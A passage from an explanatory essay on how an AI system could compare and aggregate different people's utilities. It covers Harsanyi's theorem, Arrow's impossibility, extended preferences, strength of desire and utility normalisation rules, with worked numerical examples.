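
Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. The numbers in Harsanyi's theorem represent preferences between gambles, and they may not measure the welfare that utilitarians want to add up.

Suppose we could somehow measure welfare directly, and that Ana and Ben are both cautious. Each is indifferent between a welfare of 25 for certain and a gamble with an even chance of 100 or 0. If they treat other gambles in the same way, the square root of welfare can serve as their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, since √25 = 5 is halfway between 0 and √100 = 10. Now consider two outcomes:

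| | Ana's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total welfare | Total utility (square roots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Y | 36 | 36 | 72 | 12 |

A utilitarian who adds up welfare prefers X, while Harsanyi's formula with equal weights ranks Y higher. His formula is *prioritarian* about welfare, meaning that it gives a gain in welfare more weight the worse off the recipient is.

Weymark added that the sum depends on a convention. The axioms concern only how people rank gambles, and any numbers that preserve the order represent the ranking equally well. Economists use expected utilities for convenience. If we replaced everyone's expected utility with its cube, each person's ranking of gambles would stay the same, but the social formula would no longer be a weighted sum of the new numbers.

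The philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves defend Harsanyi. Broome doubts that we have a clear intuitive concept of how *much* better one thing is for someone than another. Greaves develops the point by imagining people who store cubic packages. They agree on which packages are bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the face area or twice the volume, and they have to choose a meaning before they can say whether one package is twice as big as another. She suggests that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory, and that Harsanyi made the word more precise. On this view, the table of X and Y is misleading because there were no definite welfare figures of 100 and 36 for the utilities to misrepresent.

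Greaves also considers other ways to put a scale on welfare. A hedonist might count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states, or use some physical quantity in the brain, such as how fast certain neurons fire. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses an idea similar to the first, Edgeworth's just perceivable increment of happiness, to argue for comparisons between people. But Greaves sees no particular reason why either measure should track importance. Two states might be many noticeable steps apart even though the difference between them hardly matters. A scale based on evaluations of gambles at least reflects how much each difference matters.

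In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015), Fleurbaey and Mongin begin their reply to Sen by granting him a separate scale of welfare. They imagine a utilitarian who adds up welfare on that scale, and assume that she can extend her ranking to gambles while satisfying Harsanyi's premises. They prove that, under some technical conditions, her welfare numbers must then be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

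The utilitarian is indifferent between X and its mirror image, in which Ana has 0 and Ben has 100. Harsanyi's theorem implies that her ranking must also fit a weighted sum of the square roots. Her indifference makes the two weights equal, but equal weights put Y above X, which contradicts her ranking of X above Y. So she has to give up either the welfare figures or one of the premises.

This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts the premises. Greaves thinks it concedes too much by assuming that the separate scale has a definite meaning. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) discusses a proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but still finds the proposal inadequate on normative grounds.

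A designer could stipulate Harsanyi's scale, but would then have to treat people's attitudes to risk as evidence of how much they benefit. Suppose a woman enjoys large prizes as much as anyone but turns down gambles because uncertainty frightens her. The system would infer that large prizes add little to her welfare. Idealising her preferences might remove the fear, but a calm and well-informed person can also be cautious. Even if the scale is right, it only compares gains within one person's life. Greaves sets aside the question of weights between people, so her defence doesn't tell us whether to choose A or B.

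### Arrow's theorem and the kinds of comparison

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, from around 1950, severely limits how far the system could avoid comparing people by using a rule other than addition. Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into a social ranking with no cycles. He required a rule to work whatever rankings people have, and to rank one option above another whenever everyone does. He also required *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, meaning that the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. He proved that any rule meeting these conditions makes one person a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail.

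Majority voting can produce a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three options *x*, *y*, *z*, another ranks them *y*, *z*, *x*, and a third ranks them *z*, *x*, *y*. Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it depends on constraints they might not face, including the incomparability of different people's preferences. An AI system could collect more information than a ballot contains, such as everyone's full utility function. But Sen proved that the impossibility remains even with this information if the utilities can't be compared between people.

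A rule that makes no comparisons between people must give the same answer however we rescale each person's utilities. Suppose Ana's utilities for A and B are 10 and 1. We can rescale these to 1 and 0, to 1,000 and 999, or to any other two numbers in the same order. So if the rule can use only her utilities for A and B, they add nothing to her ranking, which already shows that she prefers A. Her utilities contain more information only when we include a third option, D, and note that, for her, B is a tenth of the way from D to A. Independence forbids the rule to use that fact, so Arrow's theorem still applies. Some rules do use the other options, for example by rescaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, and so give up independence.

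Sen classified social welfare functions by which comparisons between people's utilities they require. Such a function is meaningful if its ranking of outcomes stays the same when we replace the utility numbers with others that carry the same information.

| Comparisons available | Unanimous preference | Help the worst-off | Largest total | Half the average plus half the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
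| None | Yes | No | No | No |
| Levels only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Units only | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Levels and units | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If only levels are comparable, we may change the numbers in any way that keeps their order, as long as we make the same change for everyone. For example, replacing the welfare figures for X and Y with their square roots reverses the order of the totals, from 100 against 72 to 10 against 12. The worst-off person still does better in Y, with 6 instead of 0. If only units are comparable, we may add a different constant to each person's numbers. This leaves the ranking of totals unchanged but can change who is worst off, as it did when we subtracted 20 from Ana's utilities.

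Some rules for combining people's welfare need more than comparable levels and units. Suppose X gives two people welfare of 100 and 0, while Y gives them 36 each. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of welfare prefers Y by 12 to 10. If we add 100 to everyone's welfare, X has the higher total, about 24.1 against 23.3. This prioritarian therefore needs a meaningful zero point, perhaps a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

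### The exchange rate in every trade-off

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, note that social welfare functions appeal to AI developers because much of AI training consists of maximising a numerical objective. Since people disagree about many choices, they propose that AI systems follow only the partial ranking on which society generally agrees. For Ana and Ben, unanimity eliminates C, because Ana prefers B and Ben is indifferent between the two, and D, because both prefer B. That leaves A, which Ana prefers, and B, which Ben prefers, so agreement doesn't settle the choice.

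If the system picks A, it treats a unit of Ana's utility as worth at least 10/9 of a unit of Ben's, and if it picks B, as worth at most that much. If it refuses to choose and D happens by default, both people get an outcome they like less than B. Any rule that trades one person's gain against another's loss therefore contains an exchange rate, whether or not its designers declare it. The rate is a fixed pair of weights if the system satisfies Harsanyi's premises, but otherwise it may vary from case to case. Under a rule that always favours the worst-off, for instance, no gain to anyone else can make up for even the smallest loss to that person. Under majority voting, one person's mild preference cancels another's opposing preference, however strong.

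Some tests that seem to avoid comparing people's welfare implicitly use money as the rate of exchange between them. Under one such test, a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Greaves and Lederman find that this test rests on a hidden assumption that an extra dollar adds the same welfare for everyone, however rich they are. Suppose a new road is worth $500 to a wealthy commuter and costs a poor tenant $400. The project passes even if the commuter never pays the tenant anything. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar case, in which maximising total consumption is the same as maximising total utility if each person's utility rises in direct proportion to their consumption. A system that maximised total consumption would take $100 from a hungry family if doing so let it give a millionaire $101.

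Public agencies also use exchange rates when lives are at stake. Eckersley cites the US Environmental Protection Agency, which values reductions in the risk of death by what people are willing to pay to avoid similar risks. If an agency used each person's own figure, it would usually value the safety of the rich more. If it used one average, it would count everyone's safety equally even when some people care about it much more than others. Britain's National Health Service uses quality-adjusted life-years, which weight each year of life by its quality. An AI system that allocated doctors' time by either measure would adopt that measure's exchange rate.

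Declaring the rate lets the people affected see it and object, though it doesn't justify the rate. A designer also may not need an exact rate. To choose between A and B, the designer only needs to know whether one unit of Ana's utility is worth more or less than 10/9 of a unit of Ben's.

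## Comparing people through preferences about being someone else

Ana's preferences about her own life and Ben's about his don't determine the exchange rate between their utilities. But people also have preferences about being someone else. Someone might prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, which already involves comparing two people. Philosophers call this an *extended preference*, a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Harsanyi suggested in 1953 that extended preferences could provide the missing comparisons. The idea appeals to preference theorists because it would let a system compare people without first deciding what pleasure or friendship is worth.

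Greaves and Lederman illustrate this approach with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. These ordinary preferences don't show which of them cares more. But Makena can also rank four further possibilities, in which she is either herself or Laurence, with that person's tastes, and eats either meat or fish. If she would rather be herself eating meat than Laurence eating fish, her ranking contains a level comparison.

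Gambles turn the ranking into numbers, as they did for Ann's holidays. Suppose Makena's choices between gambles give these utilities:

| Makena's extended utilities | Meat | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| Being Makena | 10 | 6 |
| Being Laurence | 0 | 9 |

By these numbers, Makena gains 4 from having meat instead of fish, and Laurence gains 9 from having fish instead of meat. If the kitchen can cook only one dish for both of them, it should cook fish. Doubling the numbers makes the gains 8 and 18, so Laurence's gain is still larger. We could double Ana's utilities without changing Ben's because they came from separate rankings. Makena's four numbers come from one ranking, so we have to rescale them together.

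Laurence's extended preferences may be different. Suppose he rates being Makena at 5 if the kitchen cooks meat and 0 if it cooks fish, and being himself at 8 with meat and 10 with fish. On his ratings, Makena gains 5 from meat and he gains only 2 from fish, so the kitchen should cook meat. Makena and Laurence each have a full set of comparisons, but they disagree about how the gains compare.

### Whether anyone can prefer to be someone else

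It is unclear what Makena prefers when she prefers being Laurence, because they are different people and "Makena is Laurence" describes something impossible. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, gives the example of Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to choose between Cleopatra's life and Shakespeare's. If nobody could have been born centuries earlier than they actually were, Sue Dean could not have been either of them.

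Greaves and Lederman answer with a case from the philosopher John Perry. A shopper notices that someone in the supermarket is spilling sugar, but doesn't realise that it is him. He tidies up only when he comes to believe "*I* am making a mess". Beliefs about oneself therefore differ from beliefs about a named person, even when that person is oneself. Preferences can differ in the same way. Makena can want to be in Laurence's position without wanting it to be true that Makena is Laurence, which is impossible. She can want this while knowing who she is, just as a sick woman can prefer to be cured while knowing that she won't be.

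Adler doubts that preferences about being someone else tell us much about welfare. If Sue knows who she is, she can treat Cleopatra's life only as a kind of fiction, and people judge fiction differently from their own lives. As a story, she might prefer the life of an addict who loses everything and dies in the street just as she resolves to quit, but for herself she might choose a long and contented life as an accountant.

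Greaves and Lederman seem right that extended preferences make sense. But Adler's example suggests that people asked about these preferences may instead report which life makes the better story.

### Olga and Neil

Harsanyi believed that everyone's extended preferences coincide once we describe the options fully. Suppose one person would rather have a life of adventure and a taste for adventure, while another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Harsanyi thought they disagree only because the description leaves out what gave each of them those tastes. Psychological laws connect a person's genes and upbringing to her preferences, so he argued that both people will rank the options the same way if we include these causes in the description.

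Greaves and Lederman borrow John Broome's reply. Olga values understanding more than money and wants to be an academic, while Neil values money more and wants to be a banker. The options can be expanded to include the causes of these values. One option is then to be an academic who values academic work and had the upbringing that produces such values, and the other is to be a banker with the corresponding values and upbringing. Olga still prefers the first, because she doesn't much value even the combination of a high salary and a love of high salaries. Her upbringing is now part of an option's description, but it still shapes how she ranks the options.

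Full information doesn't help Harsanyi, since Olga and Neil can know all the same facts and still disagree. They would have to agree only if reason required everyone to value the same things. So Makena and Laurence can still assign different numbers, and Harsanyi needs another way to turn these into a single comparison.

### How the comparisons form a cycle

Greaves and Lederman show that reasonable ways of doing this can contradict each other. Suppose Neil would make a better academic than Olga, and she would make a better banker than he would. Each keeps the same tastes in either career. They might then rank the four possible lives like this:

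| Place | Olga's extended preferences | Neil's extended preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Neil as an academic | Olga as a banker |
| Second | Olga as an academic | Neil as a banker |
| Third | Olga as a banker | Neil as an academic |
| Worst | Neil as a banker | Olga as an academic |

Each ranking is consistent. Olga puts both academic lives first and prefers the more successful one, and Neil does the same with the banking lives. Suppose also that nobody else's preferences matter, or that everyone else has one of these two rankings.

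A preference-satisfaction theory has to respect what people prefer for themselves. Olga is therefore better off as an academic than as a banker, and Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic. The theory should also respect unanimous preferences between different people's lives. Everyone would rather be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, and everyone would rather be Neil the academic than Olga the academic. Together these give:

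| Better off | Worse off | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Olga as an academic | Olga as a banker | Olga's preference for herself |
| Olga as a banker | Neil as a banker | Everyone agrees |
| Neil as a banker | Neil as an academic | Neil's preference for himself |
| Neil as an academic | Olga as an academic | Everyone agrees |

The comparisons form a cycle, as they did when Grace and Hamid weighed health and friendship differently, so Olga the academic would have to be better off than herself.

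We could avoid the cycle by ignoring unanimous preferences, but then we would hardly be basing welfare on preferences. We could instead deny that ideally rational people could have these rankings. Olga would rather be Neil in a university than Neil in a bank, even though Neil, with his tastes, prefers the bank. Harsanyi's *principle of acceptance* rules this out, because it requires everyone to rank Neil's possible lives as Neil does. If Olga and Neil both followed it, they could agree on the two comparisons that complete the cycle only if their own preferences were circular.

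Harsanyi defends the principle by saying that a person's own preferences, not other people's ideas of what is good for him, should define his interests. Greaves and Lederman agree that the approach needs this result but deny that this makes the principle true. For example, Quinn can let Petra order whatever she likes and still think that, if he were Petra with her tastes, he would rather eat fish. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik argued that to consider another person's life at all, one must imagine being that person. But two people can imagine the same life equally well and react to it differently. Olga can fully understand Neil's love of money and still think so little of it that, if she had that desire herself, she would want it frustrated.

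### Three ways out, and what each costs

Greaves and Lederman conclude that anyone who bases comparisons on extended preferences faces a trilemma.

If "full information and rationality" means only knowing ordinary facts and having consistent preferences, the principle of acceptance is false, and Olga and Neil can have the rankings in the table. To avoid the cycle while respecting unanimity, the theory must then sometimes overrule people's informed preferences about their own lives. For example, it might rank Olga the banker above Olga the academic, against her own preference. This defeats the theory's purpose, which was to add comparisons between people to the view that a person is better off when she gets what she prefers for herself.

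We might instead require an ideally informed person to know which lives are better, and hold that it would be irrational for her to know that one life is at least as good as another without liking it at least as much. These assumptions give an argument for acceptance. If Neil prefers banking for himself, banking is better for him. Every ideally informed person knows this, so Olga must follow Neil's preference when she ranks his possible lives.

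But nothing in the theory so far ensures that people agree about whether Olga's life is better than Neil's. Suppose one ideally rational person would rather be Olga and another would rather be Neil. One life is at least as good as another only if no ideally rational person would strictly prefer the other, so these two lives are incomparable: neither is better, and they aren't equally good. A single ideally rational person who considers education a curse would make an educated life incomparable with an otherwise similar uneducated one. In a country of millions, at least two people will probably disagree about almost any two lives, so the theory would yield hardly any comparisons.

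The remaining option is to require that ideal preferences match the facts about welfare exactly, so that all ideally rational people have the same ranking. This is consistent and gives plenty of comparisons. However, Robert's ideal preferences now depend on Sarah's, because he counts as ideal only if he agrees with the others. If Sarah had never existed, his ideal preferences might have been different, even if he cares nothing about her. We could no longer work out separately what each person would want and then combine the results, as Tarleton's version of CEV does. Agreement might also require some people to give up their most basic values, and Olga could fairly ask why preferences formed in this way should count as hers.

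This option is also circular. It says that one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and that people are rational partly because they prefer better lives. Greaves and Lederman compare it to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because rational people believe it, while counting people as rational only if their mathematical beliefs are true. A machine couldn't use this account to compare lives, because it would already need to know which lives are better to identify the rational people.

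### Adler's sympathetic spectators

Adler tries to save extended preferences by redefining them. On Harsanyi's view, the person doing the ranking, whom Adler calls a *spectator*, imagines having other people's attributes and asks which she would rather have. Adler thinks this goes wrong even when she can imagine them perfectly. In a society of five people with incomes of $20,000, $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000, a spectator who cares equally about everyone might not mind whether she has the lowest or the highest income, since the society contains the same five incomes either way. Her indifference doesn't show that the poorest and the richest are equally well off.

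Adler's spectators use sympathy, which he understands as care and concern for someone. To compare two of Cleopatra's possible lives, a spectator named Sue Dean asks which she would prefer if she cared only about Cleopatra. Sue doesn't have to imagine being born in ancient Egypt, and Adler expects her concern for Cleopatra to keep unrelated moral and aesthetic wishes out of the ranking.

This doesn't work for comparisons between Cleopatra and Shakespeare, because nobody can care only about Cleopatra and only about Shakespeare at once. In such cases, Adler has the spectator *judge* which person is better off. Greaves and Lederman object that a judgement is a belief, and that Adler has therefore abandoned the attempt to base comparisons on preferences.

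Adler denies that it is viciously circular to define welfare through beliefs about welfare. A thing is red if it looks red to normal observers, and just as we can test that by asking people to look, we can ask well-informed people who is better off. But normal observers mostly agree about what is red, while a spectator who thinks only pleasure matters will judge Olga and Neil differently from one who values achievement. Adler's method lets each spectator use her own theory of welfare, so a system that used it would still have to deal with disagreements between those theories.

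Adler's account also makes the principle of acceptance optional. Someone who cares about a friend may want him to be healthy even though the friend would rather enjoy himself and accept the damage to his health. Adler therefore lets spectators disagree with a person about what is good for that person, but offers a stricter version in which each person's self-interested preferences decide how spectators rank that person's possible lives. Because Adler also requires each spectator's ranking to be consistent, the stricter version prevents the cycle.

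Spectators could compare gains and losses by judging directly whether one person's gain is larger than another's. Adler also considers measuring gains within one life by the gambles a sympathetic spectator would accept on that person's behalf. This raises the old question of whether caution about gambles reveals anything about the size of a benefit. Even if it does, comparing gains between people requires further judgements.

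### Combining rankings that differ

Adler suggests combining the spectators' rankings with the *Pooling Rule*, on which one life is at least as good as another only if every spectator ranks it at least as high. If a single spectator thinks that suffering purifies the soul, the rule cannot rank Zara's safe life above Juan's life in a concentration camp. In the version without the principle of acceptance, Neil isn't better off as a banker if Olga, out of sincere concern for him, thinks he would be better off in a university.

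Adler suggests that this may be acceptable. If facts about welfare are those that well-informed people would agree on, there may be no fact where they wouldn't agree. This is plausible for Olga and Neil, but it is much less plausible that one eccentric spectator could stop it being true that Zara is better off than Juan.

A different rule may not help. A second paper by Greaves and Lederman (2016), *Aggregating extended preferences*, adapts Arrow's impossibility theorem to extended preferences. It keeps Arrow's requirements that a rule respect unanimous strict preferences and ignore irrelevant alternatives. The rule doesn't have to rank every pair of lives, but if it ranks one life above a second and the second above a third, it must rank the first above the third. It also can't favour anyone arbitrarily, though it may give each person's preferences extra weight on questions about that person's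 own life.

They prove that, where rational preferences can vary enough, any such rule gives every person a veto. If even one person strictly prefers the second life, the rule can't rank the first as better. They call such rules "spineless". As with Arrow's theorem, using people's utilities doesn't help as long as the rule must ignore irrelevant alternatives.

Greaves and Lederman advise supporters of extended preferences to drop that condition, since they know of no good argument for it here. One rule that doesn't satisfy it, the *Kemeny–Young rule*, gives nobody a veto. It chooses the overall ranking that disagrees with the individual rankings on the fewest pairs in total. Suppose two people rank three lives *a*, *b*, *c*, and a third person ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* disagrees with the third person's on two pairs and with the others' on none, a total of 2. The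 ranking *b*, *c*, *a* disagrees with each of the first two people's on two pairs, a total of 4. The rule chooses *a*, *b*, *c*, which has the lowest total.

In this form, the rule uses only the order of people's preferences, so it gives no unit comparisons. Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a version that uses utilities. That version would also need to protect people's preferences about their own lives, because otherwise a large majority who would rather be Olga the banker could outvote Olga about her own career.

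Adler (2016), in *Aggregating moral preferences*, finds the same problem outside welfare, in theories that define moral facts by what a community of ideal advisers would prefer, because the advisers may still disagree after idealisation.

### Strength of desire as a basic fact

Greaves and Lederman think preference theorists should give up on extended preferences. One alternative is to derive comparisons between people from the structure of each person's own preferences. The other, which they call "primitivist", is to treat strength of desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people. We often talk this way, as when a parent says that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does. On this view, facts about how strongly each person desires a situation give level comparisons, and facts about how much each person prefers one situation to another give unit comparisons.

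Greaves and Lederman noted in 2016 that philosophers had hardly explored this view. Barrett (2019) has since argued, in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, that distinguishing desires from preferences is the key to comparing people. A preference relates two options, while a person can desire a single thing more or less strongly.

In *Subjectivism and Degrees of Well-Being* (2022), Barrett discusses a reply by Van der Deijl and Brouwer, who agree that this move avoids the problem of comparing people but object that no desire theory plausibly explains how well off someone is when she gains or loses desires. If we add up satisfied desires, Parfit's addict becomes better off every time he satisfies a new craving. If we take the average, a man whose only desire is fully satisfied scores 100%. If he then takes up painting, wants equally strongly to be good at it, and gets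 halfway there, his score falls to 75%, though the hobby may have done him no harm.

Even with a solution to that problem, we would need evidence of how strong people's desires are. An answer to the EA Forum question *How do you do interpersonal comparisons of the degree of desire?* points out that human nervous systems are alike, so similar behaviour probably reflects similar desires. Two people who have gone 24 hours without water presumably want it about equally. We could use such a case to set a common unit for measuring their other desires.

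The choice of case matters. Suppose Alice's and Bob's choices between gambles give these numbers, each on that person's own scale:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Water after a day without it | 10 | 10 |
| Relief from a standard pain | 20 | 40 |

If we assume Alice and Bob want the water equally, Bob wants the pain relief twice as much as Alice does. We could instead assume they want the relief equally, but then we have to halve Bob's numbers, and Alice wants the water twice as much as he does. We can tell from their choices that they differ about something, but not whether it is pain or thirst. More cases would help, because if one choice of unit made their preferences equally strong for food, sleep, warmth and water, but not for pain relief, the simplest explanation would be that Bob is unusually sensitive to pain.

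According to Gandjour's *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* (2024), the philosopher Donald Davidson held that when we interpret other people's behaviour, we naturally compare their mental states with our own and project some of ours onto them. This may explain why such comparisons come so easily, but the projections can be wrong. Gandjour concludes that recent models of comparison, like Harsanyi's, do not let us compare the strength of different people's preferences.

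No number of such cases would reveal a man who feels every desire twice as strongly as other people, because he would make the same choices as they do. He wouldn't run further for water, for example, since he would also mind the running twice as much. Only evidence other than his choices, such as his brain activity, could suggest that he is different, and using it requires an assumption about how brain activity relates to strength of desire. Without such evidence, the primitivist has to assume that people's desires are about equally strong overall.

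## Putting everyone's utilities on a common scale

A system that assumes people's desires are about equally strong overall still needs a numerical definition of "overall". *Normalisation* rescales each person's utility function by a common rule so that the system can add the results. The simplest such rule, the *zero-one rule*, sets each person's worst option at 0 and best option at 1. Ana's utilities for options A to D change from 10, 1, 0 and 0 to 1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Ben's change from 0, 10, 10 and 0 to 0, 1, 1 and 0. A now totals 1.0 and B totals 1.1, so the system picks B.

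The zero-one rule ignores everything between the two ends of a person's scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, propose three rules that take every option into account:

- *Variance normalisation* gives everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the average squared distance from that person's mean. In practice, the system divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance.
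- *Mean absolute deviation* normalisation equalises the average distance from each person's median utility.
- *Mean absolute difference* normalisation equalises the average gap between two of a person's options.

A rank method discards the sizes of the gaps altogether. It gives an option one point for every option the person ranks below it and half a point for every tie, as the Borda count does in voting. The rules give these totals:

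| Rule | A | B | A, without D | B, without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1.0 | **1.1** | 1.0 | **1.1** |
| Variance | **2.38** | 2.24 | 2.22 | **2.34** |
| Mean absolute deviation | **3.64** | 2.36 | 3.00 | **3.30** |
| Mean absolute difference | **1.94** | 1.69 | 1.50 | **1.65** |
| Rank | 3.5 | **4.5** | 2.0 | **2.5** |

Ana's standard deviation is 4.21 and Ben's is 5, so variance normalisation scales her utilities up relative to his, and A wins. But this result depends on D, which neither of them wants. Without D, the standard deviations are 4.50 and 4.71, which are close enough for B to win. Removing D also switches the two absolute-difference rules from A to B.

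The zero-one rule is unaffected here only because Ana and Ben each have another option at 0. Suppose we add an option E, worth 0 to Ana and −10 to Ben. Neither would choose it, but it doubles the length of Ben's scale, which halves the weight of his gains. A then wins 1.5 to 1.1.

The rank method gives Ana two thirds as many points for B as for A, although her choices between gambles show that B is worth only a tenth as much to her. Adding options can also change the result. If we add two versions of A that are slightly worse for both people, A beats B by 7.5 to 6.5.

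### What counts as an equal say

Amartya Sen doubted that the zero-one rule has any special claim to fairness. He suggested that one could just as well set each person's worst option at 0 and make that person's utilities for all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think there are good reasons to prefer some rules to others. Their paper is mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is true, but the same mathematics applies because each theory also ranks options on its own scale. They judge the rules by a *principle of equal say*, which for people means that each person should have the same influence over the decisions.

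Sen's alternative does badly on this test. Suppose one person loves one of four options and has utilities of 10, 0, 0 and 0, while another hates one of them and has utilities of 0, 10, 10 and 10. Their preferences are mirror images, so the gap of 10 should presumably count equally for both. Sen's rule divides the first person's utilities by 10 and the second person's by 30, so the first person's gap counts three times as much.

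Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the principle precise in two ways. One starts from a person who is indifferent between all the options. Her utilities are all the same, and she has no influence on the result. The further someone's utilities are from being all the same, the more influence she has, so an equal say means an equal distance from indifference. Ana's nearest indifferent neighbour has her mean utility, 2.75, for every option. We can treat the four utilities as coordinates and measure the straight-line distance between the two points:

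√(7.25² + 1.75² + 2.75² + 2.75²) ≈ 8.41.

For Ben the distance is 10. With four options, this distance is always twice the standard deviation, so equalising the distances is the same as variance normalisation.

Other ways of measuring distance lead to other rules. Adding up the sizes of the four differences, rather than their squares, gives mean absolute deviation. Using only the largest difference gives the zero-one rule. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they concede that this choice isn't obviously right and that the argument for it is inconclusive on its own.

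Their other argument uses voting power, the chance that one voter decides an election when nothing is known about how the others will vote. Suppose a system gives Ana's utilities a tiny extra weight. The chance that this reverses the order of two options is proportional to the gap between them on her scale. Her gap between A and B is 9 and her gap between B and C is 1, so the extra weight is nine times as likely to change the first comparison. If an equal say means an equal chance of changing the outcome, we should give everyone the same average gap between options, as mean absolute difference normalisation does.

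But a change between A and B also matters nine times as much to Ana. Her expected benefit from the extra weight is therefore 9 × 9 = 81 times as large for that pair, so it depends on the *square* of the gap. Equalising the average squared gap is the same as equalising the variance. The proof assumes that the other people's combined preferences are equally likely to favour any option, and that each option's presence in a decision is independent of which others are present. It also requires the system to measure Ana's benefit on the same scale it uses to make decisions.

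Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it is more natural to count how much a person gains as well as how often she gets her way. Variance is the only rule that both arguments support, so they tentatively conclude that it is the best rule of this kind. But each argument relies on a judgement about what influence is, and someone who thinks that having a say means having a chance to decide the outcome can reasonably prefer mean absolute difference.

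### All the choices one might face

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have a reply to the problem with D. They call rescaling the utilities separately for each decision a *narrow* method. They prefer a *broad* method, which sets each person's scale once, using the average variance over all the sets of options that might come up. Whether D is available today then makes almost no difference.

Narrow methods, which scale each person's utilities using only the options in the current decision, can produce cycles. When there are only two options, any such method gives each person's favourite the same advantage over the other option, so the result is a majority vote. Across three such decisions, a majority can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Narrow methods also ignore how much more a decision matters to one person than to another. If a canteen is deciding whether to use peanut oil, a man who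 slightly prefers the taste has as much weight as a woman with a severe allergy.

A broad method requires far more information: which decisions a machine might face, how likely each one is, and how much every person values every option in them. The machine would also have to use the probabilities it had before seeing any evidence, because otherwise people's weights would change with each new piece of evidence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that we would often have little idea how to apply the method. They say they are looking for a criterion of what is correct, not a practical procedure, but the designers of a machine need both.

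The machine would also have to decide what counts as one option, such as whether painting a hall light blue and painting it a very slightly lighter blue are one option or two. Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic Utility Comparison* (2018) shows that duplicate options don't change the results of the zero-one rule but do affect those of the other rules.

He gives another reason to worry about variance when the options are complete policies that tell the system what to do in every situation. Suppose the system will face one of two equally likely decisions, one about a garden, which only Ana cares about, and one about a library, which only Ben cares about. Each decision has a good and a bad answer, and Ana's and Ben's utilities have the same standard deviation. Now suppose the garden proposal might be printed in red or blue ink, with equal probability. A policy can give a different answer for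 each colour, so many policies now give Ana the good answer for only one of them. This halves the variance of her utilities and raises her weight by about 41%, although nobody cares about the ink. Averaging the variance over separate decisions, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest, would avoid this result, but duplicate options within a decision would still affect the weights.

Armstrong says that in a sense their joint work failed, because none of the rules was clearly better than the rest in every way. To his surprise, the zero-one rule, which he calls the dumbest, had the best formal properties. It ignores duplicates and irrelevant details, and it treats mirror-image preferences alike. But he doesn't see why the worst possible outcome should affect a person's weight, and he suspects that this would make a system vulnerable to extortion. Another rule equalises the distance between each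 person's average and best option. It doesn't treat mirror-image preferences alike, but it appeals to him most because an agent's job is to do better than chance.

A reader's comment on Armstrong's post gives a practical reason to prefer variance. Listing every possible policy is usually impossible, so a system would have to work from a sample. A few thousand randomly chosen policies normally give a good estimate of the standard deviation, but they may easily miss the worst policy, which the zero-one rule needs.

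*Best Utility Normalisation Method to Date?*, a later post, replaces the average option with the *random dictator* policy, which picks one person at random and does whatever that person wants most. The gap between each person's expected utility under this policy and the utility of their best option sets their scale. Options like D don't affect the scales, since nobody would pick them. But if Ana would choose A and Ben would choose B, the rule makes their losses from a random choice equal, so A and B tie. The same happens to the favourites of any two people who disagree. A good enough compromise could beat both, but the table doesn't contain one.

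### Modest wants beside single-minded ones

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the zero-one rule because of a case about moral theories. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose values range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The strict theory puts every lie at the bottom of its scale, so under the zero-one rule a lie is as bad on that theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. The rule therefore requires Sophie to tell the truth, even though she thinks the strict theory is almost certainly false.

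The same thing can happen with people. Suppose Otto cares only that the system never lies, so every option with a lie has utility 0 for him and every other option has utility 1. Rosa's scale runs from years of torture to the best life she can imagine, and losing her house would lower her utility by 0.01. If a lie could save houses like hers, the zero-one rule would forbid it unless more than 100 such households were at risk. Variance normalisation gives Otto less weight. If half the options involve a lie and Rosa's standard deviation is 0.05, then on the new scale the lie lowers Otto's utility by 2 and losing a house lowers a household's by 0.2, so saving 11 houses would be enough to justify the lie.

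But variance gives a different kind of fanatic more weight than people with modest wants. Suppose there are 100 equally likely options. A modest woman would be perfectly content with 90 of them and equally unhappy with the other ten. A fanatic wants exactly one option and thinks the other 99 are equally worthless. In general, if someone puts a fraction *p* of the options at the top and the rest at the bottom, variance normalisation makes the gap between top and bottom

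1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)).

This is 3.33 for the modest woman and 10.05 for the fanatic. Because he is harder to please, he can outvote three people like her.

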